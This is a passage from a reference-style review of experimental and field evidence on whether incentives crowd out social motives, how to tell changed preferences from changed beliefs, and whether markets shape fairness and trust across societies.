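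Roberto Galbiati and Pietro Vertova separated the effect of a stated obligation from the effect of money more directly. In a public goods game, they told 210 Italian students a non-binding minimum contribution, set at zero, a low level or a high level. In some conditions, players who gave less than the minimum risked a penalty and those who gave more had a chance of a reward. A stated obligation raised contributions by itself, and raised them more when combined with a weak incentive. Making the incentive stronger did not raise contributions further, and the strong incentive had no effect without a stated obligation.

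Galbiati and Vertova think the weak incentive drew attention to the obligation. It may also have led each player to expect that others would comply. Their design comes closer than most to testing for crowding-in because it measures the effects of the obligation and the incentive both separately and together.

### When the other players do the punishing

Fehr and Simon Gächter let members of a group pay to reduce the earnings of others after seeing what each had contributed. Low contributors who lost money this way gave more in later rounds, even when the experimenters reshuffled the groups after every round so that whoever had paid to punish them could not benefit.

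Bowles and Polanía-Reyes suggest that people feel ashamed when someone with nothing to gain pays to punish them. But the experiment did not measure shame, and a selfish player could also have contributed more just to avoid losing money again. Experiments in which disapproval does not affect anyone's earnings provide better evidence. In one, David Masclet and colleagues let 140 American and French students assign one another up to ten disapproval points. While the sanctions lasted, these points raised contributions about as much as fines did. After the sanctions ended, players who had been fined contributed more than players who had received only disapproval.

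Abigail Barr had similar success with 602 villagers in Zimbabwe. Contributions rose after players had to announce what they had given and others could tease or criticise them. Villagers may have more to lose from criticism than students do, because they go on living together after the game and may depend on their neighbours' good opinion.

Punishment by peers doesn't always support cooperation. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter ran the same punishment game with 1,120 students in 16 places. Some players punished people who had contributed more than they did. This was common in Athens and Muscat, rare in Boston, and more frequent in countries where the rule of law and norms of civic cooperation were weak. The opportunity to punish raised cooperation overall, but in many of these places it lowered players' average earnings. In related experiments, high contributors who were punished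 went on to contribute less, and some players took costly revenge.

Whether a punishment is public also matters. Erte Xiao and Daniel Houser imposed weak fines on 72 American students in a public goods game. The fines promoted cooperation when the whole group was told about them, even though nobody could identify the person fined, but undermined it when only that person knew. In another experiment, with 180 Colombian fishermen, Maria Claudia López and colleagues found that people contributed substantially more when their contributions might be revealed to the group, while a private reminder of the harm done by not contributing had no effect on average. A fine raised contributions further, but its size made no difference. Private fines can also work, as they did in the Colombian game with tokens.

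### Voting fines, plastic bags and speed limits

The clearest field cases involve penalties too small to matter financially, because any large change in behaviour must then come from something else. Some Swiss cantons used to charge a token fine for not voting. Patricia Funk found in *Is There an Expressive Function of Law?* (2007) that turnout fell significantly after cantons abolished the fine. By contrast, allowing people to vote by post had no effect on turnout, even though it made voting considerably easier.

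Bowles and Polanía-Reyes conclude that the fine had worked as a reminder of civic duty. The comparison with postal voting is of limited help, because postal voting also makes it harder for neighbours to see who has voted. Funk later argued that this reduced the social pressure to vote, which could have cancelled out the gain in convenience. The cantons also chose when to abolish their fines, and may have done so when people were already losing interest in voting.

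Ireland began taxing plastic shopping bags in 2002, and within two weeks their use had fallen by 94 per cent. Bowles contrasts this with the fine for late parents at day-care centres in Haifa. The Irish government introduced its tax after long public consultation and a campaign about the damage plastic bags do, whereas the day-care centres gave parents no reason for the fine. A shopper also chooses a bag deliberately and in front of others, while a parent may be late by accident and unseen by most other parents.

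All of this may have helped, but the Irish figures don't show how many shoppers would have given up plastic bags purely to save money. The bags had been free, and bringing one's own is easy. Tatiana Homonoff later found that a five-cent tax on disposable bags in the Washington, D.C. area reduced the share of shoppers who used them by more than 40 percentage points, while a five-cent bonus for reusable bags had almost no effect. People often react more strongly to a small loss than to an equal gain, so a bag tax can work well without strengthening anyone's concern for the environment. Kranton adds that the Irish may simply have learned from the campaign and the tax that plastic bags are harmful, in which case their preferences didn't change.

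Tom Lane, Daniele Nosenzo and Silvia Sonderegger measured the effect of law on norms directly in *Law and Norms: Empirical Evidence* (2023). They asked roughly 7,000 people in Britain, the United States and China how socially appropriate various acts were, and paid them for matching other people's answers. Many of the acts fell just above or just below a legal threshold, such as a speed limit or a minimum age. Driving slightly above the limit is hardly more dangerous than driving slightly below it, so a sudden drop in approval at the limit is probably due to the law. The researchers found that crossing a legal threshold could make an act markedly less acceptable, which is strong evidence that laws affect what people believe others approve of. The study does not show how much those beliefs change what people do, or whether the respondents themselves thought worse of the act.

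### Can anyone design an incentive that strengthens motives?

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes conclude that crowding-out results from what people take an incentive to mean, rather than from money itself. They think this meaning depends on who imposes the incentive, how it is explained and who gains from it. In Fehr and Rockenbach's trust game, when the investor demanded most of the joint gains and threatened a fine, trustees returned 22 per cent of what they could have kept, compared with 60 per cent when he had chosen not to use the fine. The threat made no significant difference if the investor left the trustee at least half of the gains. Resentment is one possible reason for the low returns, but a selfish trustee might also have preferred to pay the fine when the investor asked for too much.

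The Boston Fire Department's experience fits the same account. In 2001 the department replaced unlimited paid sick leave with a 15-day limit and docked the pay of anyone who exceeded it. Ten times as many firefighters called in sick that Christmas and New Year's Day as the year before, and the commissioner cancelled their holiday bonuses. The following year they took 13,431 sick days, up from 6,432. They may have been angry at being distrusted, or come to regard the 15 days as leave they were entitled to use.

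Bowles and Polanía-Reyes suggest that policymakers show the people affected by an incentive how the behaviour it encourages benefits society. People are then more likely to support its purpose and less likely to find it unjust or controlling. Bowles illustrates this in *The Moral Economy* by rewriting the Haifa notice. In his version, a council of parents thanks everyone for being punctual and explains that lateness makes children anxious and keeps teachers from their own families. Parents with a perfect record for three months receive 500 shekels at the holiday party. Those who come more than ten minutes late pay 1,000 shekels towards a celebration for the teacher of the year, unless a committee accepts their excuse.

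Bowles says only that his notice might have worked, and Kranton points out that nobody has tried it. A trial would not show whether moral messages strengthen incentives, because his fine of 1,000 shekels is a hundred times the original. Day care costs 1,400 shekels a month, so a fine that large would probably make parents punctual however the centre announced it. The after-school fine in Asnières also came with consultation and a stated reason, but nobody can separate their effect from that of the scheme's other features.

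Kranton's main objection is that the right message depends on details a general rule cannot supply. The Haifa centres may not have had a parents' council, and the parents might have been appalled to hear people's fines announced at a party. She also describes two studies that could lead an official recruiting dedicated health workers to opposite conclusions about whether job advertisements should emphasise career or pay. In Zambia, health workers recruited through an advertisement stressing career advancement were more effective than those recruited through one stressing service to the community. In Uganda, an advertisement that emphasised the highest possible pay attracted more applicants, but they were less socially motivated.

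The same incentive can have opposite effects in two countries. Iris Bohnet and colleagues gave investors in a trust game the option to reduce the earnings of trustees who betrayed them. This option made Saudi investors substantially more likely to trust their partner and American investors substantially less likely to, so testing it in only one of the two countries would have led a designer to the wrong conclusion about the other.

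A piece in Boston Review argues that Bowles treats citizens as people for a wise legislator to improve and says little about their part in making the rules. The voting experiments give this objection some practical support. If people respond better to rules they have chosen, a government may gain more from letting them choose the rules than from improving the wording of its notices. But the Colombian villagers responded the same way to fines whether or not they had chosen them, so a vote does not guarantee success.

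Researchers have tested several parts of Bowles's advice one at a time, mostly in laboratory games. The Irish and Haifa cases helped inspire the advice, so they cannot serve as independent tests of it. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes concede that existing evidence is not enough for planners to predict the effect of a new incentive. In a proper test, researchers would state their prediction first, then vary the message while keeping the fine the same. In a day-care study, some centres would post only an explanation of why punctuality matters, some only a ten-shekel fine, some both and some neither. If the fine and the explanation together reduced lateness by more than the sum of their separate effects, the explanation would have made the fine a complement to the parents' sense of duty.

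## Telling a changed preference from a changed belief

A trial like that would count late parents without showing why their behavior had changed. A fine may make a mother care less about the teacher who waits with her child, which is a change in preference. Or she may care as much as before but now believe that waiting is little trouble for the teacher, that a ten-shekel fine is the worst penalty for being late, or that most other parents come late. These are changes in belief, and they could produce the same number of late pickups.

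Whether parents' beliefs or their preferences have changed matters to a manager who wants them to arrive on time again. A letter might correct a false belief within a week, but a parent who has stopped caring about the teacher could believe the letter and still come late.

### Three explanations for one contribution

This illustration uses the subsidy model described earlier, with figures made up for this reference. The cost of contributing is again a²/2, so a citizen's contribution equals the value to her of each unit she gives. Each unit brings her a benefit φ of 2 from the project and satisfies a social motive worth 4, so she contributes 6. The government then introduces a subsidy of 1. She would contribute 7 under separability, but she contributes 5.

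The subsidy may make the project feel like a business deal and halve her social motive, from 4 to 2, while the subsidy lasts (2 + 1 + 2). Living with the subsidy may instead have permanently reduced her motive to 2, which gives the same sum. Or her motive may still be 4, but she takes the subsidy as a sign that the project is useless and now believes φ is 0 (0 + 1 + 4).

| Explanation | Subsidy in force | In force, belief corrected | Subsidy withdrawn | Withdrawn, belief corrected |
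|---|---|---|---|---|
| The situation halves her motive | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Her motive has fallen for good | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| She believes the project is useless | 5 | 7 | 4 | 6 |

An observer who assumes separability and knows that φ is really 2 subtracts the benefit and the subsidy from her contribution of 5, and estimates her social motive at 2 in every case. If she has only changed her belief about the project, his estimate is wrong from the start. If the subsidy halves her motive only while it is in place, his estimate becomes wrong when the subsidy ends.

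Withdrawing the subsidy shows whether the effect was temporary, but not whether a lasting effect comes from a changed preference or a changed belief, because she gives 4 either way. To tell these apart, researchers also have to correct her belief, which is harder because they must know which belief to correct. Habit also weakens the withdrawal test, since a real person may keep giving 5 after the subsidy ends simply because she is used to it.

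### Four ways to separate beliefs from tastes

One approach is to make the incentive uninformative. Bénabou and Tirole argue that workers take a generous bonus as a sign that the task is unpleasant, but this applies only if the person who sets the bonus knows something about the task. If a computer draws the bonus at random and the worker knows this, she can't learn anything about the task from its size. If she puts in less effort when an informed employer chooses the same bonus, the difference is due to what she infers from his choice.

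Bremzen, Khokhlova and colleagues (2015), in *Bad News*, designed an experiment that separates this informational effect from the direct effect of the reward. Most participants correctly took a high reward as a sign of a difficult task, which discouraged them even though the money itself motivated them. The experiment shows that a reward can reduce effort through beliefs alone, but not how often real bonuses signal a difficult task.

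Setting incentives at random prevents people from learning anything from the choice of incentive, but their beliefs can still change in other ways. A fine that no player chose, like those Houser's team imposed on trustees, can still change what a player thinks is normal in the game or what she expects others to do.

Researchers can also ask people what they believe, and pay them for accurate answers when the answers can be checked, as with how much the other players will give. But people asked after a choice may give a reason they found only afterward. In Kosfeld and Falk's control game, agents said after playing that they had taken the minimum as a sign of distrust, and some may have been justifying a choice they had already made. If researchers ask before the choice, the question itself may influence it. People also tend to assume that others are like them, so a player who has become more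 selfish may report lower expectations of others for that reason. Adjusting for her stated beliefs would then hide the change in her preferences.

A third approach is to give everyone the relevant facts in advance, so that they learn less from the incentive. This is hard to do without also making an appeal. In a public goods game with 98 Australian students, which Bowles and Polanía-Reyes describe, Andrew Reeson and John Tisdell told some players in a single sentence that everyone would earn more if everyone contributed. Those players contributed much more than players who did not see the sentence. Perhaps they had not already worked out what the sentence said, in which case it changed their beliefs, but they may equally have read it as a request.

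The last approach is to test whether the effect carries over to an unrelated situation. Stephen Burks and colleagues had 252 Swiss and American bicycle messengers play a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moved after seeing the other's choice. When the first mover had cooperated, messengers whose firms paid by performance were 12 to 15 per cent more likely to defect than other messengers. The game had no obvious connection to delivering parcels, so beliefs about the job cannot easily explain the result. Beliefs about what the partner would do cannot explain it either, because the second mover already knew the partner's choice.

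The weakness of the messenger study is that messengers were not randomly assigned to firms, and selfish people may look for jobs that pay by performance. Burks's team restricted the sample to messengers for whom this seemed unlikely, which helps, but not as much as random assignment would.

Benedikt Herrmann and Henrik Orzen avoided that problem with 116 British students. Some competed against another student for a prize, while others faced the same incentives in a task they did alone. All then played a prisoner's dilemma, and those who had competed cooperated less. Herrmann and Orzen suggest that the contest put students in a mood of rivalry that some could not "immediately 'turn off'". Carrying a mood from one game to the next is different from changing a belief, but it hardly amounts to a new preference either.

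### What people do after an incentive ends

While an incentive is in force, its direct effect can hide any damage it does to motives. Huffman and Bognanno (2018), in *High-Powered Performance Pay and Crowding out of Non-Monetary Motives*, point out that field studies have mostly compared separate groups of people, a design best suited to detecting crowding-out from weak incentives. Strong incentives usually raise output even when they weaken motives. Removing the incentive removes its direct effect, so a researcher can compare people who have experienced it with people who have not while both groups face the same prices.

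Economists have long disagreed about what such comparisons show. Fehr (2001) reports that Frey and Jegen thought the evidence for crowding-out was compelling, while Canice Prendergast found "little conclusive empirical evidence" for it. Prendergast objected to how psychologists had interpreted their experiments on rewards.

In *A Simple Mechanism for the Efficient Provision of Public Goods*, Falkinger, Fehr and Gaechter tested a tax-and-subsidy scheme that rewards players who contribute more than average to a public good and taxes those who contribute less. The scheme raised contributions. According to Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, who also cite a personal communication from Gächter, the 196 Swiss students under the scheme gave almost exactly what a selfish player would. Without it, they gave more than a selfish player would until late in the game. After the scheme ended, those who had experienced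 it gave 26 per cent less than those who never had.

Habit alone would have raised contributions, since the students had become used to giving more. But they may also have become used to working out which contribution paid best. And they had watched the others give what selfish players would, so those willing to give only if others did had reason to expect smaller contributions. Either of these changes could produce the 26 per cent drop even if no student had become less generous.

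Reeson and Tisdell unexpectedly imposed a minimum contribution for four rounds and then removed it. Contributions rose while the rule was in force, then fell to 20 per cent below their level before it. Their earlier working paper, *Markets, Motivations and Public Goods* (2007), also used a competitive tender. Players who had been expressing social preferences began to maximize profits, and the effects of crowding-out persisted after an institution was removed.

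The 20 per cent figure compares early rounds with later ones, and cooperation in these games often declines with repetition even when the rules stay the same, so some of the fall might have happened anyway. Players may also have taken the minimum as a sign of how much was enough, or come to expect that others would give no more than they had to.

In *Incentives, Decision Frames, and Motivation Crowding Out*, Irlenbusch and Sliwka (2005) studied a game in which an employer offers a wage and a worker then chooses how hard to work. Workers made less effort when employers could add a piece rate to the fixed wage than when they could not, and effort tended to fall even further once the piece rate was no longer available. Irlenbusch and Sliwka think piece rates changed how both sides saw the situation, so that workers looked after themselves instead of cooperating.

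If so, the effect of the framing persisted after the framing ended. But workers may also have learned something about their employers from the pay those employers chose, or felt less inclined to work after losing a source of income. Benndorf, Rau and Sölch (2019), in *Gender differences in motivational crowding out of work performance*, found a similar fall when they replaced a piece rate with a single payment. Men who had never had the piece rate did not show this fall, so the single payment alone did not cause it. Additional treatments ruled out several other explanations. However, the fall came from a minority of men, and women worked as well as before, so it is not evidence of a general change in how people value work.

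Iris Bohnet, Bruno Frey and Steffen Huck varied how likely a court was to enforce contracts between 154 American students, then gave everyone weak enforcement for the last rounds. Students who had started with intermediate enforcement became less trustworthy, while those who had started with weak or strong enforcement became more trustworthy. Habit could explain why people were honest after strong enforcement, but not why they were honest after weak enforcement. The students' learned expectations of one another could explain both results.

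### Matched donations in Zurich

The Zurich donation experiment followed people for much longer. Every semester, students at the University of Zurich decide at home whether to give 7 francs to a fund for students in financial difficulty and 5 francs to a fund for foreign students. In *Do Subsidies Increase Charitable Giving in the Long Run?*, Meier reports that the university told 600 randomly chosen students that an anonymous donor would add 3 or 6 francs if they gave to both funds. Meier compared 532 of them with 10,847 other students over seven semesters.

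While the offer was in force, the share giving to both funds rose by 1.7 percentage points among students who received it and fell by 2.7 points among the rest. In the following semester, a larger share of the students who had received the offer gave nothing, and the gap between the groups grew from about 1 percentage point to 4.1. After allowing for differences between individual students, the increase was statistically significant in that semester but not in either of the next two.

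Perhaps these students had given more than usual one semester and were making up for it the next. Meier tested this by looking at students who had always given the full 12 francs and so could not have given more. Those who had received the offer gave an average of 10.6 francs the semester after, compared with 11.1 among the others, and then returned to the same level.

Students may instead have counted the donor's money as part of their own gift and cut back accordingly. In that case, the larger match should have caused the larger drop. The estimated drop was larger after the smaller match, at 0.53 francs compared with 0.33. Meier and the 2012 survey both draw conclusions from this difference, but it is smaller than its margin of error, so it rules out very little.

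Meier says that his data cannot distinguish between several remaining explanations. Students may have enjoyed giving less once someone had tried to influence them, or looked for another charity that would match their gift. They may have seen the match as a sign of mistrust. Or they may have concluded that the funds needed an incentive because few others were giving, and stopped giving too. A habit of giving can't be the explanation, because it would have raised donations after the match ended.

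The return to normal is only weak evidence against a permanent change in preferences, because students left the university and the later estimates are less precise. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes nevertheless cite this experiment as evidence that incentives alter how people learn new preferences. If the matching offer changed what these students valued, the change seems to have worn off within about a year.

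### When the employers change and the workers do not

The experiments in *Incentives crowd out voluntary cooperation* (Gächter, Kaiser and Königstein, 2025) show how easily one can mistake a change in someone's circumstances for a change in her preferences. They used eight versions of a game in which an employer offers a wage and a worker chooses an effort from 1 to 20. Each unit of effort earns the employer 35 points, and each unit above the first costs the worker 7. With only a fixed wage, a selfish worker would choose an effort of 1. In some versions, employers could also set a fine or a bonus of up to 80 points. An 80-point fine or bonus makes it worthwhile for a selfish worker to choose an effort of up to 12, which costs 77 points, but not 13, which costs 84.

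Some players had fixed wages in all three phases of the game. Comparing them with players who had fines or bonuses in the middle phase controls for the ordinary decline over time. After the fines or bonuses ended, workers who had experienced them made less effort than they otherwise would have. By the usual test, this looks like endogenous preferences, and the 2012 survey lists what appears to be an earlier version of the study as evidence for them.

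Workers tend to return a generous wage with more effort. Gächter and colleagues then looked at the wages and found that the effort workers gave for a given wage had hardly changed after the incentives were removed. They were working less mainly because employers were now offering them less. Suppose a worker adds one unit of effort for every 20 points of wage. If her employer cuts the wage from 200 points to 100, she adds 5 units instead of 10, although her sense of fairness has not changed.

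The question is then what changed in the employers. They may have become less generous, or come to expect less in return for a good wage. Some may also have become used to offering low fixed wages, since the employer's best contract when players are selfish combines a bonus of 80 points with a fixed wage of −3. Whatever the reason, an observer who had recorded only the workers' effort would have wrongly concluded that the workers' motives had changed lastingly. The other withdrawal experiments with employers and workers could be misread in the same way unless the analysis accounts for the wages offered.

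### Late parents and new laws

In Haifa, lateness stayed high after the fine ended, so the fine cannot have merely suppressed a motive while it was in force. In the illustration, a lasting change in either taste or belief makes contributions fall again when the subsidy ends, because the subsidy's direct effect disappears. Similarly, lateness in Gneezy and Rustichini's second day-care study rose further once the fine ended. This is evidence that the fine deterred some lateness but also did lasting damage. It does not establish whether the fine weakened the parents' consideration for the teacher or changed their beliefs.

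Nobody tried correcting the parents' beliefs. After the fine ended, some centres could have told parents what would happen to families who were often late, others how long the teachers had to wait, and others nothing. If lateness fell back to its old level once parents knew of a serious penalty, that would suggest they had come to think there was none. But the same penalty would also have to be announced at other centres before any fine, because otherwise the announcement might just be a new deterrent. The effect of telling parents about the teachers' wait would be even harder to interpret, since it would remind them of a duty as well as inform them.

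Laws are harder to test because governments rarely repeal them at random. Lane and colleagues measured what people thought others approved of. A law can change behaviour through these beliefs without changing anyone's own opinion of the behaviour.

Behaviour that persists after a law is repealed could also reflect either a changed preference or a changed belief. In Cooter's example, a smoking ban leads people to expect support if they object to a smoker. Suppose the government repeals the ban and nobody starts smoking in waiting rooms again. Each person may dislike smoke only as much as she did before the ban, and object only because she expects others to back her up. Researchers would have a better test if they asked people privately what they think of smoking in a waiting room, then told them how their neighbours had answered. If a smoker lights up after learning that nobody there minds,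 he had been refraining because of what he believed about other people.

### How much of the evidence shows changed preferences

Very little of the evidence shows a lasting change in preference that beliefs cannot explain. The 2012 survey lists nine studies in which incentives may have affected how people learn preferences. Six are laboratory experiments, which are too short to show whether an effect lasts. The other three studied the Haifa fine, the Zurich donations and the messengers. Beliefs could explain the results of the first two. The messenger study is the best candidate for a lasting change in preference, but the messengers were not randomly assigned to their jobs.

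Bowles and Polanía-Reyes say only that such results are consistent with endogenous preferences. They think people in these experiments learned new preferences, but add that no experiment had yet tested the learning process described in their models. Newer work often has the same limitation. Lancker (2025) finds that a decline in giving fits a model in which private incentives lower the marginal utility of giving, most of all among generous donors. But people could also give less because they believe their gifts do less good, and generous donors could then cut their giving most because they were giving more to begin with.

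Short experiments can show that a belief is enough to explain an effect, but they don't show that incentives leave preferences alone. An hour with a fine may have no lasting effect on a student's values even if twenty years of fines would, so these experiments provide almost no evidence about how a lifetime of piece rates affects a person.

### Where the line is hard to draw

Whether a taste or a belief has changed depends partly on how we describe what a person wants. In the illustration, the citizen thought the project was useless and still had a social motive of 4, which makes sense only if she enjoys giving for its own sake. If she gave to help her neighbours, she would lose that motive once she believed the project did nothing for them. She would contribute 1 under the subsidy and nothing after it, even though she cared about her neighbours as much as before. Her preference would have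 changed if we describe it as "likes contributing", but only her belief would have changed if we describe it as "likes helping".

If preferences are defined over final outcomes, many apparent changes in taste count as changes in belief. Taken far enough, this approach can't be proved wrong by any observation, which is also the fault of Stigler and Becker's consumption capital. If a parent stops caring, one can always say she learned that caring was less rewarding than she had thought.

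Moral judgements are harder to classify. After Falk, Fehr and Zehnder removed the minimum wage in their experiment, workers still held out for higher pay because their idea of a fair wage had risen. This could be called a change in belief if fairness is a matter of fact, or a change in preference if it is an attitude. Repeating the experiment would not settle which it is, because that is a question about ethics.

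People can also hold beliefs about their own tastes. The child who decides that she was drawing for the prize has changed a belief about herself, and may enjoy drawing less as a result. A researcher can tell a parent how long the teacher waited, but has no comparable fact to give the child about how much she likes to draw.

For a forecaster, the useful distinction is whether information would reverse the change. If parents came on time again after being told the truth about the teachers and the penalties, the forecaster could treat the problem as one of belief. If they understood and accepted the information but still came late, the forecaster would have to treat their priorities as different, even if a philosopher might classify the change another way.

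## Markets and social preferences

If incentives form lasting preferences anywhere, markets are a likely place, because many people spend their whole working lives selling their labour and buying what they eat. Philosophers disagreed about the direction of the effect long before anyone ran an experiment. Montesquieu wrote in the mid-eighteenth century that "wherever there is commerce, manners are gentle". A century later, Marx and Engels wrote that the bourgeoisie had left "no other nexus between man and man than naked self-interest".

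*Endogenous Social Preferences* (Carpenter, 2005) describes how markets could make people treat each other better or worse. People who specialize cannot produce everything they need, so they have to keep dealing with one another, and anyone who behaves badly loses trading partners. But large markets also make dealings anonymous and competitive, which gives people less reason to care about the other party. The two effects could occur in different kinds of market. Neither has to involve a change in preferences, since a merchant may be polite only to keep his customers.

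### Five ways an institution might shape preferences

In *Endogenous Preferences*, Bowles (1998) complained that earlier writers had matched economic systems to values without explaining how one produced the other, and he proposed five ways this could happen. He defined preferences broadly to include values and habits, but only those that people carry into situations unlike the one in which they acquired them. Some of his evidence meets that test better than the rest.

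Markets may frame a choice as one in which self-interest is acceptable. In Rwanda, Catherine André and Jean-Philippe Platteau found that custom required people to share inherited land with relatives who had too little, but not land they had bought. Alvin Roth and colleagues ran a market game and a bargaining game in four countries. In both games, selfish players would leave one side with everything. The market game quickly reached that result in all four countries, while bargainers offered far more than selfish players would. Bowles concluded that markets bring out selfish motives people already have, which would make the effect state-dependent. That conclusion may be too strong, because a fair-minded trader who holds out for an even split loses the deal to a rival, so the outcome looks selfish even though she isn't. Bowles knew of no evidence that choices made in a market frame persist outside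 it.

Markets also reward people with money, which may weaken their interest in the activity itself. Besides psychologists' experiments on rewards, Bowles cites William Upton's field study of 1,261 prospective blood donors in Kansas City and Denver. Payment made people with a strong record of giving substantially less likely to donate and had no significant effect on the others. Bowles does not treat this as a problem specific to markets, since supervision and deadlines can also weaken interest, and the choices that markets offer may strengthen people's sense of deciding for themselves.

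The third channel concerns which norms survive. Helping a trading partner costs something, so helpers may disappear from a population unless they gain in some other way. In a village, people can retaliate against a cheat, they know his reputation, and honest people can deal mainly with one another. Anonymous, brief trade weakens all these protections. The last of them is easy to put into numbers. Suppose helping costs the helper c and gives her partner b. With probability δ, a person meets someone of her own type, and otherwise she meets someone at random. A helper's chance of meeting another helper is then higher than a non-helper's by exactly δ, so helpers do better if

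δb > c.

With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, helpers come out 0.5 ahead if δ is 0.5. If a new market mixes the villages and δ falls to 0.2, helpers end up 0.4 behind, and people who copy whoever is doing well will gradually stop helping.

Florencia Mallon's history of the central highlands of Peru fits this account. Villagers owed labour to communal projects such as roads and irrigation. When many of them took jobs in distant mines in the early twentieth century, they began sending cash instead, and eventually the village could not enforce even these payments. But they may have cared about the village as much as before and stopped contributing only because nobody could make them.

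Some markets depend on trust. In Thailand, Ammar Siamwalla found that wholesale rice traders dealt with one another impersonally, because buyers could easily check the quality of rice. Buyers of raw rubber could not easily check its quality, so they relied on sellers they trusted. Bowles therefore expects norms to weaken most in markets that are closest to the textbook ideal. In a later model, *A cultural-institutional market failure* (2011), he argues that traders ignore this damage when they choose how to do business, so an economy may use markets more than is best for its income.

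Bowles's fourth channel is work. Over three decades, Melvin Kohn and his collaborators found that people who direct their own work also value self-direction more in their children and their leisure. People who value self-direction may seek out independent jobs, but data that followed the same workers over time suggested that their jobs also affected them. Robert Karasek studied Swedish workers between 1968 and 1974, when employers were experimenting with job design. Those whose jobs became more passive also became more passive in their leisure and in politics.

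These studies come closest to meeting Bowles's own test, because raising children is unlike working in a factory. But they are better evidence about authority at work than about markets, since Kohn found the same pattern in communist Poland as in the United States and Japan.

An experiment by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer bears more directly on incentives. Some groups of five played a public goods game with rules that made contributing the most profitable choice, while others played the standard game. All groups then played the standard game. Among groups that had been allowed to talk, those that had started with the modified rules contributed less in this second game. Frohlich and Oppenheimer think these players had never needed to consider what was fair. Alternatively, the other groups may have learned from their discussions whom they could rely on.

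The fifth channel is upbringing. Herbert Barry, Irvin Child and Margaret Bacon compared 79 mostly non-literate societies and found that how a society made its living predicted whether it raised children to be obedient or assertive. Robert Edgerton found that herders valued independence more than farmers did. Farmers in mainly herding tribes valued it almost twice as much as farmers in farming tribes, so people may absorb values from their society's main livelihood as well as from their own. Most of the societies Barry's team studied made little use of markets, so their results show that an economy can affect upbringing but not whether markets do.

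Bowles admitted that few of these effects had evidence strong enough to "convince a confirmed skeptic". He wrote that nobody knew how long such traits last after a person leaves the environment that produced them. He recommended running the same economic experiments in very different societies.

### Games in fifteen small-scale societies

In *"Economic Man" in Cross-Cultural Perspective*, Henrich, Bowles and colleagues (2005) report ultimatum games played by foragers, herders and farmers in fifteen societies. In each game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the sum among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58 per cent among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia.

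To measure market integration, the field researchers stood in a line and swapped places until they agreed on how to rank the societies they had studied. They averaged this ranking with others for settlement size and political complexity to form an index. Offers were higher in societies that scored higher on this index, and also where people depended more on cooperating with others outside their close family. Together, the two measures accounted for 47 per cent of the variation in average offers.

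This measure was subjective, and it cannot separate the effect of markets from that of political complexity, because the rankings for the two had a correlation of 0.91. The ultimatum game is also a poor measure of generosity, since a selfish player will offer a lot if she fears a refusal. In several societies, the average offer was just above the highest offer that a very pessimistic player would have expected her partner to refuse. Carpenter cites a similar problem in Zimbabwe, where resettled villagers had better access to markets and made higher offers, but were also less certain about what their partners would accept.

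The second round improved on both points. Henrich and colleagues (2010), in *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, measured market integration as the average share of calories that a community's households bought rather than grew, hunted or fished. The figure was zero among the Hadza, Tanzanian foragers, and 100 per cent in Accra and Missouri. They added the dictator game, in which the recipient cannot refuse the offer, and the game with third-party fines described earlier.

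In the dictator game, the correlation between a population's average offer and its market integration was 0.72. After adjustment for religion, income, education and other characteristics, the predicted offer was 17 percentage points higher in a community that buys all of its food than in one that buys none. This is a large difference, since average dictator offers ranged only from 26 to 47 per cent. The differences in the other two games were about 10 and 11 points. Five of the fifteen populations had also taken part in the first round. Two populations from New Guinea made unusually high offers although they bought little of their food.

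Correlation across fifteen societies cannot show that markets caused the generosity. Traders may prefer to do business with people who already treat strangers fairly. Courts, schools and missionaries often arrive along with markets, and any of them could have changed how people treat strangers. Adjusting for religion and education helps only if the researchers measured these influences well. In their first study, Henrich and colleagues said they could not determine the direction of causation.

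Comparisons within societies give weaker evidence that markets affect social preferences. In that study, wage labour did not predict ultimatum offers in six of the groups tested, although it did among the Orma of Kenya. Among the Tsimane of Bolivia, a village's distance from the nearest market town made no difference to offers. The Achuar and Quichua of Ecuador live together and often intermarry, yet the Achuar offered 43 per cent on average and the Quichua 25. The researchers had paired them at random, so both groups faced the same risk of refusal.

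Henrich and colleagues respond that norms belong to communities, so a woman who never trades may still follow a norm that her neighbours learned through trade. They therefore did not restrict their analysis to differences within communities. The argument is plausible, but it leaves them with far fewer independent comparisons than the study's 2,148 participants.

Offers in the games may also reflect a norm for that kind of situation rather than how generous people are in general. The players divided cash with someone they could not identify, which is more like trading in a market than sharing meat with relatives. The Hadza made low offers even though they share food widely in daily life. People in market societies may have an additional norm for dealing with strangers without caring more about other people overall.

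### Neighbours with different livelihoods

Comparing people within the same village avoids many of the differences between societies. Agneman and Chevrot-Bianco (2023), in *Market Participation and Moral Decision-Making*, ran experiments with 543 people in 13 Greenlandic villages. Some earned their living in the market, while others still depended heavily on hunting, fishing and personal exchange. According to Marginal Revolution's *The Invisible Hand Increases Trust, Cooperation, and Universal Moral Action* (2022), players rolled a die in private and earned more by reporting a higher number. Nobody could tell whether a particular player had lied, but if a group's reports were higher on average than chance would explain, some of its members must have. In some versions, a lower report benefited another person, either from the player's own community or from outside it.

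Villagers who took part in the market behaved more morally and, according to a Lund University summary, discriminated less between their own community and outsiders. Because neighbours share the same village council, shop and weather, comparing them gives better evidence of the market's effect than comparing Missouri with the Hadza. But people choose their livelihoods to some extent, and employers or customers may prefer someone honest, so more moral villagers may have been more likely to enter the market.

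Marginal Revolution also describes an experiment in Italy by Delia Baldassarri, in which people were more likely to return lost letters where market exchange was more common, whether the letters concerned their own group or outsiders. Returning a letter involves no cash and nobody is watching, so the result does not depend on how people interpret a laboratory game. However, the experiment compares places that also differ in other ways.

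In *Market Exposure and Human Morality* (2023), Benjamin Enke studied the folklore of 943 pre-industrial groups. Groups with money and trade between communities had more stories about trust, helping others and moral rules that apply to everyone. He found similar patterns when he compared neighbouring groups, and when he used old trade routes and ecological diversity to predict where markets would develop. These predictors help to rule out the possibility that moral people created the markets. However, trade routes also spread religions and ideas that could have influenced the stories, and a society may tell stories about honesty because dishonesty is a problem there.

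### Experiments that create a market

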